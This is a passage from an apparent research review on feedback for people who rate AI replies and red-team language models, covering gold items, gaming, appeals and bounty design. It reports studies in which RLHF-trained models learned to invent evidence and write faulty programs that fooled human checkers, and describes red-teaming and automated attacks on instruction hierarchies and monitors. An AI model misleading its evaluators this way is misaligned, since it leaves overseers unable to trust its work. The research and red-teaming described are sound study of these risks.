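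Feedback that rewards agreement would hide this kind of difference. Suppose 70% of raters think that suggesting a therapist is enough, and 30% want the chatbot to say that it is an AI. If raters learn after each label whether it matched a randomly chosen colleague's, about 70% of the time those in the minority will be told that theirs didn't. Some will start giving the majority's answer. If all of them do, agreement will be perfect, and the reward model will learn from labels that no longer include the minority's view.

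### Errors that fool the checker too

Agreement can also hide a mistake that everyone makes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training can make such mistakes more common. They trained small language models with RLHF to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. Those judging the story answers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

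After RLHF, people approved more of the outputs, even though they were paid for accuracy and the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people's approval rate rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. Their approval of incorrect programs rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

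The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

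Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people, but think the experiment exaggerated the effect. The original human study still shows that people can approve wrong answers most of the time, even when they earn more for being right.

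Later work also found that approval can rise while honesty falls. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

An employer often gets its reference answers from another person, who can be fooled by the same errors as the rater. Suppose a wrong answer fools 65% of people, and the checker who writes the reference answer has the same three minutes as the rater. If their mistakes are unrelated, a rater who correctly rejects the answer will be told they were wrong 65% of the time. Correctness feedback would then teach good raters to trust convincing errors. Adding a second checker wouldn't help much, because that person would probably be fooled too. The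 checker needs something the rater lacked, such as more time, the full source or better tests. Wen and colleagues could identify faulty programs because they had an average of 34 tests for each, while people in a pilot study wrote only two or three.

### Feedback without a reference answer

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later. If a rater approves a program that crashes a month afterwards, the employer can show them the input that crashed it. This is good feedback on facts, but many outcomes take too long to appear or are too hard to trace. One of Jafari's psychiatrists observed that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. By then the rater will have forgotten the reply, and nobody will know whether it caused the delay. An employer can avoid some of this wait by making practice items from old cases whose outcomes it already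 knows.

Expert panels are quicker, and they cancel out some of the scattered errors. If one expert's ratings have reliability r (here, the intraclass correlation), the average of k experts has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For active listening, where r is 0.295, a panel of four would reach 0.60, which researchers commonly call good. For boundaries, where r is 0.087, the panel would need 16 members. Even a very reliable average would only show what psychiatrists think on average. It wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, and it wouldn't remove an error that all the experts share. Panels are most useful for factual questions that experts know more about than raters do. On other questions, the employer should keep the range of scores and tell raters that experts disagree.

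An employer can test a rater's consistency without knowing outcomes or consulting experts. The employer can repeat an item after a few weeks, reword it, or swap the order of two replies, then show the rater both answers. A rater who is told "You gave this reply 30 last month and 80 today" can reconsider without being told which score was right. They may discover that they were careless, or that they had changed their mind for a good reason.

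These tests can't detect a rater who is consistently wrong. The rater who trusts polite, well-organised replies would approve the bleach reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues add that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent even if the employer meant "emotionally supportive". The employer can find such differences only by asking raters how they understand the question.

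When the correct answer is unknown or disputed, a reviewer can still give feedback on a rater's reasons. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they start, so that each rating comes with the standard used to reach it. A reviewer can then check whether the rater's factual claims are true and whether the score follows from that standard. For Wen's story questions, a reviewer could check whether a quotation that persuaded the rater actually appears in the story. This would catch invented evidence, but it might miss a subtle flaw in the argument.

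Feedback on reasons takes longer, and people can invent good reasons for a score they gave on instinct. Jafari and colleagues didn't test their recommendation. The trial of AI comments at ICLR is a reason for some caution, because reviewers explained themselves better but showed no sign of judging papers more accurately. An employer might save feedback on reasons for items where raters disagree or change their answers.

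For the reply to the hopeless user, the reviewer could first ask whether the rater noticed that the chatbot never said it was an AI. If they hadn't, they may want to change their score. If they had, and they think suggesting a therapist is enough, their 4 follows from their standard and the reviewer has no factual error to correct. The company may still want a 2, but it should then tell the rater that this is its policy and explain why, so the rater can apply it without being told their view was a mistake.

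## When do scores lead to gaming or disengagement?

If the company also pays a bonus to raters who match its reference answers, the rater who gave the reply to the user who felt hopeless a 4 has a reason to enter a 2 next time, whether or not they understand the policy. Raters may respond quite differently when scores are used to set their pay and decide whether they keep their jobs than when scores are used to help them learn.

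A score that decides access to work has to be accurate for each individual, while a score used only for teaching can be rough. A rater who is told they did badly on medical questions, when they just happened to get five hard ones, wastes perhaps an hour studying. But suppose a rater is right on 85% of items, sees 20 gold items a week, and is suspended for any week below 80%. They will score below 80% by chance in about 17% of weeks, so they have an 84% chance of at least one suspension within ten weeks, even if the quality of their work never changes.

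Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes a similar contrast among workers who received feedback from AI software. Workers could put the feedback in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense when managers used it for coaching. When managers used it to evaluate performance, much of the context disappeared and the results became somewhat arbitrary.

Scores often have serious consequences in data work. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 31% of respondents said they had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that Chinese platforms often pay only after a task has passed its check, so workers can spend hours on tasks and earn nothing.

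### How a guesser can outscore a careful rater

Imagine two raters who choose between two labels. One works carefully and is right on 85% of everything. The other recognises 80% of the gold items, answers those correctly, and guesses on the rest, which makes them right half the time. If r is the share of gold items a rater recognises and g is their accuracy when guessing, then

gold score = r + (1 − r) × g = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

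| | Careful rater | Guesser who recognises gold items |
|---|---|---|
| Score on gold items | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on ordinary items | 85% | 50% |
| Correct labels on 900 ordinary items | 765 | 450 |

The guesser scores higher than the careful rater after learning to recognise more than 70% of the gold items. A company that ranked raters by gold score would then pay the bonus to the guesser and might drop the careful rater, whose labels it should keep.

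Gaming also makes scores unreliable evidence of whether feedback works. If the guesser recognised 40% of the gold items last month and 80% this month, their score would have risen from 70% to 90%. The company might credit its new training programme, although the guesser's labels on ordinary items are still no better than coin flips.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs have several parts, and an employer can measure some better than others. If the parts compete for a worker's time and attention, rewarding the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. In a standard example, teachers whose pay depends on test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity or clear thinking because the tests don't measure them.

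The argument is easy to apply to gold items. Suppose a company pays $1 for each correct gold item, one item in ten is gold, and taking care raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 85%. If raters can't tell which items are gold, care on any item earns them an average of

0.1 × 0.35 × $1 = 3.5 cents.

Raters who can tell which items are gold earn 35 cents by being careful on a gold item and nothing by being careful on an ordinary one. Raising the bonus to $5 makes care five times as valuable to raters who can't tell. For those who can, it still adds no reward for care on ordinary items, and it gives tired raters another reason to save their energy for the gold ones.

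Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can produce better work than a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure. This conclusion assumes that people will do some good work without a bonus, out of interest or professional pride. A company that pays a flat rate may not get much effort from people who dislike the job and expect to lose it soon.

Employers also measure speed, which can lead raters to neglect part of the job even if they don't recognise any gold items. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker for the vendor Telus described getting five minutes' pay to check a video that could be three hours long. A rater might spend two minutes looking up bleach and vinegar, and an employer that records speed but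 not searches would see only that the rater was slow.

### Workers who knew which items were gold

Gold items are expensive because someone competent has to establish the right answers, so companies have few of them and show the same ones to many workers. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who pool information can use this repetition to work out which items are probably gold, even if no worker sees the same item twice. They estimated that these workers could answer only half of the items, or in some conditions a fifth, and still keep their scores high enough to stay on the job.

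They then tested what people do with this knowledge by having crowd workers use a browser tool that marked the gold items correctly, marked them unreliably or stayed inactive.

| | Accuracy on ordinary items | Accuracy on gold items |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inactive | 66% | 82% |
| Gold items marked correctly | 89% | 87% |

Workers who could see which items were gold spent more time on those and less on the ordinary items, as the economic argument predicts. But they were also more accurate on the ordinary items than workers who couldn't tell which items were gold. When gold items were marked unreliably, workers took about as long and did about as well as those who saw no marks.

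Checco and colleagues suggest that hidden monitoring is stressful and that removing the uncertainty let people concentrate. They rightly say the result needs corroboration. The workers were using the tool for the first time, on a short job, so they had little time to learn how much they could get away with. The researchers also openly sympathise with crowd workers and present the tool as a way to give them more power over the companies that hire them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who can cheat will.

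Even without the tool's help, workers in the inactive condition scored 16 points higher on gold items than on ordinary ones, perhaps because the gold items were easier. An employer who saw the same gap in its own data could easily mistake it for gaming.

Gold items with obvious answers make gaming more likely. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using comparisons with highly certain answers to check people who rate language models. This is fairer to raters, who won't lose money over a matter of taste. But a rater who sees only obvious gold items may learn to recognise them by how obvious they are, and their score won't be a good measure of how they handle difficult replies.

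### Reputations from other workers

Companies can avoid gold items by having workers check random samples of each other's ordinary work. *Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues) tested this in a two-week field experiment that randomly assigned 300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to a "guild" or a control group. Both groups rated anonymous samples of their peers' work from 1 to 4 and wrote comments. In the guild, the ratings moved workers between public levels with different recommended pay rates, and workers received the comments on their work. In the control group, the ratings had no consequences and workers didn't see the comments on their own work.

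The researchers also measured each worker's true accuracy with gold items. Peer ratings correlated with true accuracy at 0.36 in the guild and 0.18 in the control group. Average ratings were also lower in the guild (2.5 against 3.0), which left more room to distinguish good work from bad. Workers' approval rates on Mechanical Turk, the reputation score that employers there normally rely on, did not significantly predict accuracy.

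Whiting and colleagues conclude that peer ratings are more accurate when they affect people's standing, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The correlation was 0.36 in the guild, which was statistically significant, and 0.18 in the control group, which was not. Even if all 300 workers contributed data, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p of about 0.09). The researchers were also testing a system they had designed themselves.

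A correlation of 0.36 means peer ratings account for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. That might be enough to choose whose work to check first, but far too little to decide whom to dismiss. Peer review also can't catch an error that everyone shares, and it creates its own incentives. One guild member complained that reviewers were being harsh to prove they deserved their higher level.

### What workers report

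Most evidence about scoring in real AI projects comes from workers with a grievance or companies defending themselves. The union and the campaign group TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, another reason to be cautious about the percentages. The interviews are more useful for showing how scoring can go wrong. A worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover many of the AI replies in the job. Another described weekly quality-control tasks but no training for the more complicated work.

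Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's contractors had used AI to do their labeling. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects and a fourth who had trained models for various companies. One had lost the job for using AI and told Cox that they "felt no joy in the work". The fourth paid no attention and chose outputs at random, or deliberately chose the worst one. Four interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Mercor, which employed two of the four, said that it bans the use of language models on its projects and removes anyone it catches, but it has an interest in reassuring its clients.

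Vendors differ on whether using AI counts as cheating. The union's report quotes a senior rater for the vendor GlobalLogic whose managers told raters to ask Google's Gemini instead of doing their own research, to get more data points. A contractor who moved from that project to one of Mercor's could lose their job for using AI as their last manager had instructed.

Call centres, where software now scores every conversation, offer an analogy. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in the United Kingdom and interviewed union representatives at eight centres. Some workers' scores dropped without explanation after the software arrived. They didn't know whether it was penalising their tone, their accent or what they said, so they couldn't tell how to improve. According to the union representatives,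 the scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. A rater who gets an unexplained score of 82% has much the same problem, although call-centre agents talk to customers rather than judge AI outputs, and the interviews came from one side of a dispute over pay.

### Telling gaming from confusion

A low or suspicious score can have several causes, and each calls for a different response. A rater who games the gold items knows how to do the work but saves the effort for items that are scored. A disengaged rater puts less effort into every item. A confused rater may be working hard but applying the wrong standard, like the psychiatrist who scored boundaries differently from a colleague. The employer can tell these cases apart by secretly having other people check a random sample of each rater's ordinary labels.

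| | Gold items | Ordinary items | Time spent | After clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Accurate | Inaccurate | Longer on gold items | Little change |
| Loss of effort | Getting worse | Getting worse | Falling on both | Little change |
| Confusion | Wrong on certain kinds | Wrong on the same kinds | Normal or long | Better on those kinds |

A small check can identify blatant guessers. If the company checks 20 ordinary labels per rater and investigates anyone with fewer than 15 right, it will miss about 2% of people who guess. It will also investigate about 7% of raters whose true accuracy is 85%, so a low result should lead to a conversation or a larger check before anyone loses work.

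Gold items may just be easier than ordinary ones, so the gap in a rater's accuracy between the two should be compared with the typical gap among all raters. A second test is to introduce new gold items of the same difficulty. The careful rater will still score 85% on them, but the guesser will fall from 90% to 50% until they learn to recognise the new items.

A rater whose accuracy is well below 50% when choosing between two replies is doing something other than guessing. Sabotage could explain it, as with Cox's fourth contractor, but so could misreading which end of the scale is good or following a misleading cue, as some people comparing human and AI writing did in the experiment by Milička and colleagues. The quickest way to find the cause is to ask the rater to explain a few labels.

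All of these comparisons can fail to detect AI use, because a chatbot may be accurate on both gold and ordinary items. The company might include items that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people get right. But such items will become harder to find as models improve, and a rater who makes the same mistake as a chatbot may not have used one.

When raters quit, the average score can change even if no individual's score does, as may have happened in the crowd-work experiments by Doroudi and Dow. The average can rise if weaker raters leave, or fall if the best raters find better jobs. An employer testing a new score should therefore count everyone who started, compare each person's work with what they did before, and ask those who leave why they did.

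### Hidden and refreshed checks

Checco and colleagues found it expensive to counter gaming by adding more gold items and replacing them often. In one of their examples, increasing the gold set from 4.4% to 12.4% of items would have raised labeling costs by 54%. Always using the gold item that workers had seen least made no significant difference. They thought keeping the same workers longer was more promising, since each new worker has to pass an initial test that exposes more of the gold set. They also considered flagging people who answer too fast, but this would also flag honest raters who work quickly.

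Checking a random sample of ordinary labels after the rater has submitted them is harder to game, because nobody chooses which items to check until the work is done. It takes a second person's time, and that person may share the rater's blind spots, but it doesn't require keeping a set of answers secret. In the guild experiment, the researchers budgeted about 10% of workers' earnings for such reviews.

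Raters could also be allowed to say they don't know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* mentions a payment system by Shah and Zhou that encourages workers to skip questions they aren't confident about. The union's report says that Google once encouraged raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. If skipping costs raters money, confused and lazy raters will both guess, and their labels will look the same.

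### Explaining the errors

Once a company explains why a rater got a gold item wrong, the rater knows that it was a gold item and may tell others. The company should then retire the item from scoring and use it for practice. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the lost secrecy may be worth it. In its experiment, Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around every face in a photograph. The researchers measured how well each box matched the correct one by dividing the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered.

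Workers without feedback averaged 73.7% on this measure. Workers in another group learned after some images that the image had been a check. They then saw the correct boxes beside their own, with a warning that they could lose future tasks if their work was poor. They averaged 75.5%. When a bonus for accuracy replaced the warning, the average was 74.7%, which was not significantly different. Workers who were paid more for images with more faces, but got no feedback, averaged only 69.1%.

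The most successful version reached 79.3%. It added a running score, bonuses for good work, and extra checks after a failure, and it blocked workers who failed three checks in a row and had a low enough average. Some of the gain probably came from blocking the worst workers. Many people in the groups with checks also left after a few tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues, who did the research at Amazon, which runs Mechanical Turk, saw this as a good sign because they thought careless workers were leaving. They may be right, but careful workers who resented the checks could have left too.

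Workers who had checks throughout the job stayed accurate, while those who had them only at the start got worse. This suggests that the checks worked partly by maintaining effort. Finding faces is easier to explain than judging a chatbot's advice, because a worker can see a missed face at once.

Explanations are riskier when the employer suspects cheating. Under the internal guidance that Cox obtained, reviewers were not to explain why they suspected someone of using AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This makes some sense, but the signs reviewers looked for included repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and finishing very quickly, and an honest rater who writes that way or works fast has no way to answer the accusation. The company could keep these clues out of everyday feedback and still have someone other than the accuser hear the rater's side, perhaps by asking the rater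 to talk through a recent task.

### Appeals and human review

Mistakes in the reference answers are especially harmful when the accuracy target is high. Suppose a company requires 97% accuracy, as the worker in Texas reported, and 4% of its reference answers are wrong. A rater who judges every item correctly will score 96% and fail. The rater can pass only by predicting some of the company's mistakes and copying them.

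Appeals can correct faulty gold answers as well as raters' scores. If ten raters dispute the same gold item for the same reason, the company should check the item before it questions their work. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that workers can report a faulty answer only if they know they have been checked against it, which is another reason to show raters the items they were marked wrong on.

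A right of appeal does little good if nobody has time to consider appeals. A former worker for the platform Outlier told the union's researchers that people without expertise in the subject had marked down the worker's answers. Managers then advised the worker to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing, because appeals took too much work to handle. The union's report also describes a worker who was suspended without pay for three months and received what looked like an automated reply from support, until a manager who knew them got them reinstated. Whoever reviews an appeal needs to understand the subject, see the original item and the reason for the score, and have the authority to change the score.

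At the call centres, workers seemed less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Pannini and Benassi also found that many managers had only a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, so their reviews weren't necessarily competent. Centres that allow appeals may be better employers in other ways, and workers' feelings don't show whether the scores are accurate. No study here tested whether appeals improve raters' labels. A company could estimate how many of its scores were wrong by reviewing a random sample, including scores nobody appealed.

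### Keeping practice apart from pay

An employer could give raters practice items that don't count towards pay, and base decisions about bonuses or dismissal on random checks of ordinary work. Raters could then make mistakes and ask questions during practice without losing money. This also fits feedback intervention theory, in which a threat to someone's livelihood shifts their attention from the task to themselves.

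The experiments don't show whether the separation would improve accuracy. Every version of the feedback that Hettiachchi and colleagues tested came with a warning or a bonus, so the effect of the explanations alone is unknown. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* cites a 2011 study by Harris in which rewards based on gold items made workers more accurate. Financial incentives can evidently help when the measure is sound, so removing them altogether is risky.

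In a fair test, the company would give all raters the same practice items and explanations, and tell a random half that their results affected their bonus. It would then compare the accuracy of the two groups' ordinary labels, and how often each group asked for help or said they were unsure. If the bonus raised practice scores but not the accuracy of ordinary labels, raters would have been learning the practice set.

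Raters should be paid for practice time even when their practice scores don't affect their pay. In the union survey, 26% of respondents said they received no pay for training. A rater who loses money by studying an explanation has good reason to skip it, and many crowd workers in Doroudi's study seem to have skipped theirs.

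## What feedback helps red-teamers find more kinds of failure?

Raters can practise on items with known answers, but nobody can give a red-teamer a list of all the ways a model can fail. Red-teamers do get feedback from the model itself. Someone trying to get dangerous cleaning advice from a chatbot can see within seconds whether it warned them or recommended mixing bleach and vinegar. The red-teamers' employer decides what other feedback they get, which can affect whether they look for new kinds of failure or more examples of a kind they have already found.

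### How feedback steers the next attempt

Red-teamers can see from the model's replies which attempts are getting closer to producing a failure. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea tested chatbots for stereotypes about their own group. Most struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success. They also reused what had worked. For example, one participant built five of eight attempts around the same approach, changing the details.

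A reviewer's verdict comes after the model's reply and can correct the red-teamer's own reading of it. Kim's participants couldn't decide whether 14 of their 82 attempts had succeeded. Without a verdict, a red-teamer may abandon a real failure or keep pursuing a harmless one. A rejection needs to include the reason. If the failure wasn't real, the red-teamer needs to learn what counts as a failure, but if someone had already reported it, they only need to look elsewhere.

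If the company pays a bounty for every accepted record, the easiest way for red-teamers to earn more is to slightly vary an attempt that has already worked. If it pays only for the first report of each failure, they have a reason to look for different failures, but also to hide their notes from colleagues. A leaderboard encourages people who care about their rank to focus on whatever it counts.

Feedback on what is still untested can point red-teamers to areas they hadn't thought of. They might learn, for example, that the team has tried cleaning products many times but never medicine doses. To give this feedback, someone has to keep a coverage map, a record of what the team has tested and found. The interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) suggest that the map should include conversations with several turns and risks to specific groups. Only three of the practitioners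 reported developing tests for such conversations, and participants tended to consider risks to people in general, overlooking groups such as teenagers and older adults. A map can only list gaps that somebody has thought of, so red-teamers also need time to search without it.

### Forty failures or eight kinds

Suppose one red-teamer, the repeater, records 40 failures in a week, all involving dangerous mixtures of cleaning products. Another, the explorer, records 12 failures of eight kinds, including wrong medicine doses and invented laws. Four kinds appear once and the other four twice.

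| Measure | Repeater | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | 40 | 12 |
| Number of kinds | 1 | 8 |
| Failures + 10 points per kind | 50 | 92 |
| Half as much credit for each repeat | 2 | 10 |

A count favours the repeater and a coverage measure favours the explorer. A company could combine them by giving one point per failure and w points per kind. The two red-teamers then tie if

40 + w = 12 + 8w,

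so any w above 4 puts the explorer ahead. But a score that ranks the explorer first may still encourage both of them to repeat themselves. Suppose another hour on cleaning products would produce eight more failures, while an hour spent elsewhere would produce one, with a 50% chance that it is of a new kind. Searching elsewhere earns more only if

1 + 0.5w > 8,

which requires a w above 14. With 10 points per kind, the explorer wins the week easily, yet the best way for either of them to add points is to go back to cleaning products.

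Giving less credit for each repeat solves this. If the first failure of a kind earns one point and each repeat earns half as much as the one before, nobody can earn more than two points from one kind, and the repeater's 41st failure earns almost nothing.

The 40 failures may still be useful, because developers need enough examples to train a fix and check that it works when users word things differently. A kind of failure that could poison people also matters more than several kinds that are merely rude. Red-teamers can inflate a coverage score by recording bleach with vinegar and bleach with ammonia as separate kinds, so someone else should sort the records, perhaps treating two failures as different kinds only if they would need different fixes.

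The same records give a rough idea of how much is left to find. A formula from the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as

(kinds seen exactly once) / (all failures recorded).

This is 4/12, or 33%, for the explorer and 0/40 for the repeater. The zero means the repeater's way of searching has stopped turning up anything new, though the model may still have more than one weakness.

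### When only success counts

Automated red-teaming, in which developers use one language model to attack another, shows how strongly a reward for success alone can favour repetition. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that one of their attackers had settled on a successful pattern, with the word "invisible" in 78% of its test cases. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), researchers removed the part of the reward that encouraged variety, and the attacker's prompts collapsed into a very narrow set.

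Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, rewarded an attacker only for success and tracked how varied its attacks remained. Tava turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measured the average distance between attacks with the same aim, and divided this by the untrained attacker's average. After 12 rounds of training, each with two updates to the attacker, this ratio was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, so the attacks had lost more than a third of their variety. The success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so an early check would have missed the later loss.

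Tava had no comparison run that rewarded variety, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the reward rather than the training method. People are also less single-minded than a trained attacker. They get bored and curious, and 14 of Kim's 20 participants wanted more than the 45 minutes they had. Still, paying people for each failure they find also tempts them to repeat an attack that works.

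Contest organisers have tried to reward variety too. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023) describes a plan for a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. The organisers would update a leaderboard every week with each participant's confirmed successes, but would measure creativity and award badges for it only at the end. *DataPerf* (2022) explains that creativity meant coverage of different types of attack. Participants could plan for the badges, but their weekly feedback would cover only their successes. A company could report both every week. In a later *Adversarial Nibbler* paper, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) describe the contest as it ran, with a public leaderboard and independent people checking the entries. Everyone could see the leaderboard, so we can't tell from the contest how the leaderboard affected participants' searches.

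### A bounty for hard targets

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise at OpenAI that tested whether people could still break a version of GPT-5-Mini trained to keep following its higher-priority instructions when a user tries to override them. The 127 red-teamers worked remotely from across the United States, and each took on ten assignments, which paired a system with a type of task. On top of base pay, OpenAI offered an unusual bounty. It put in $30 for every person working on an assignment, and those who succeeded shared the total. Most assignments had 17 people, so the bounty was usually $510.

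Splitting a fixed sum among those who succeed makes success worth more on harder targets. With 17 people and $510 to share, each successful person gets $85 if about six succeed (36%) and $255 if two do (12%). The rule also discourages people from sharing their methods. Guo and colleagues wanted this because sharing would make individuals look more capable than they are. A company seeking coverage might want red-teamers to share, so that they can avoid repeating failures others have already found.

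| Target | Average attempts per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 36% |
| Hardened model | 52 | 12% |
| Hardened model with a monitor checking replies | 43 | 7% |

Guo and colleagues interpret the extra attempts as extra effort. Part of the rise could have happened without extra effort, because people who stop once they succeed will make more attempts on a model that is harder to break. Suppose every attempt on a given model has the same chance of success and everyone gives up on it after the same number of failures. The figures then imply that people gave up after about 41 attempts on the original model and 56 on the hardened one. If they had given up after 41 on both, the average would still have risen from 33 to 39. On these assumptions, people were more persistent with the hardened model, but by less than the raw averages suggest.

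The exercise doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because Guo and colleagues varied only the target. Against the hardened model, people had fewer successes to learn from and earned more money for each one, so either could have changed their behaviour. Every group worked for a bounty and received the same kind of feedback. With the monitor, attempts fell to 43 even though success was rarer still, so effort didn't simply rise with difficulty. The results also show how often people broke a particular rule, not how many kinds of failure they found. Any variety came mainly from the organisers, who gave each person ten different types of task.

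### Instructions and coverage

Instructions affect where red-teamers look for failures, even before they receive any feedback. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave people a very open task, essentially to make the AI behave badly, and collected about 40,000 attacks. They thought these seemed more varied than the attacks in an earlier dataset from Meta, whose instructions defined categories of harm, but they didn't measure the difference. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used a more structured method called STAR, in which templates gave red-teamers specific and varied assignments. This let the organisers plan how broadly the team would search.

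Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, used automated attackers to test how much the wording of instructions matters. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. They then had a language model rewrite five sets of instructions written for people, with one version of each set for every combination of three types of harm and three levels of detail, or 45 versions in all. A single attacking model followed each version to write 100 attacks against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500. Another model judged which attacks had succeeded.

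| How the instructions named the harm | Harm to autonomy | Physical harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad type only | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Narrower type | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| One specific harm | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for harm to autonomy and for physical harm. For psychological harm, the narrower type had the lowest success rate and the specific one had the highest. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). If an exercise found little physical harm, readers should therefore ask what the red-teamers were told to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that failing to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, and that a team's make-up also affects what it covers.

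Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1% against 18.7%). This evidence is weaker, because the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The success rate also doesn't measure how many kinds of failure the attacks find. Examples give attackers a pattern to imitate, so they could raise the success rate while making attacks more alike. People may also respond to instructions differently from a language model, and Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not a replacement for them.

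### An automated judge that guides the search

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, built an automated system that uses verdicts to decide what to test next. One model writes a test, a target model responds, and a judge model decides whether the response was a failure and how serious it was. The system keeps a running tally for 12 types of risk. In most later rounds, it draws a random number for each type from the distribution

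Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

where n is the number of tests so far and f the number of failures, and it tests the type with the highest draw. The average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2). A type with 10 failures in 20 tests averages 50%, while a type with one failure in 50 averages about 4% and rarely comes up. An untested type also averages 50%, but its draws vary widely, so it often gets a turn. The system therefore pursues known weaknesses without forgetting the areas it has barely tested. It also requires the test-writer to vary the setting and format of each test.

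For every target model, this approach found failures at a higher rate than replaying a fixed set of prompts. But fixed replay lacked both the test-writer and the judge's feedback. To isolate the effect of the feedback, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to run the same system with the verdicts withheld or shuffled.

Researchers tested all 49 pairings of seven test-writers and seven judges against one target. The choice of test-writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The judge mattered more in some pairings. With the strongest test-writer, the target's failure rate ranged from 28% to 77% depending on the judge, though some of that range may come from strict judges counting more responses as failures. If the same pattern holds for people, a company might gain more from hiring skilled red-teamers than from improving the verdicts they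 receive.

Verdicts didn't guarantee variety either. When Zhang and colleagues tested AI agents, the system found one productive weakness, involving malicious tools, and spent much of its remaining budget on variations of it. A company could still use the running tally to suggest what its human team tests next, while leaving people to decide how. It would want to limit how long the team spends on any one weakness.

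### Distress and support

When Kim's participants succeeded, they read insults about a group they belonged to. They rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10 and the mental demand at 7.0. Their distress rose sharply during the 45-minute task, by about 1.1 standard deviations. This figure divides the average change by the spread of individual changes, so it isn't directly comparable with effect sizes that compare two groups. Participants also felt afterward that others valued their group less, though their personal self-esteem did not clearly change. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this came from insults about their own group and how much from reading offensive material in general.

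Success meant getting the chatbot to produce something discriminatory, which made the feedback emotionally confusing. Participants felt both proud and hurt when they succeeded, and many felt both relieved and disappointed when the chatbot refused. One person who never succeeded had repeatedly drawn on painful experiences, and felt ashamed.

Kim and colleagues suggest giving red-teamers credit for safe replies too. This would help with coverage, because a map can't show which areas are safe and which are untested unless red-teamers record their failed attempts. Careful workers would also get credit for two hours spent on a robust model, unlike the Outlier worker who earned nothing without breaking the model. The company would need to check that people had made a serious attempt, since safe replies are easy to collect.

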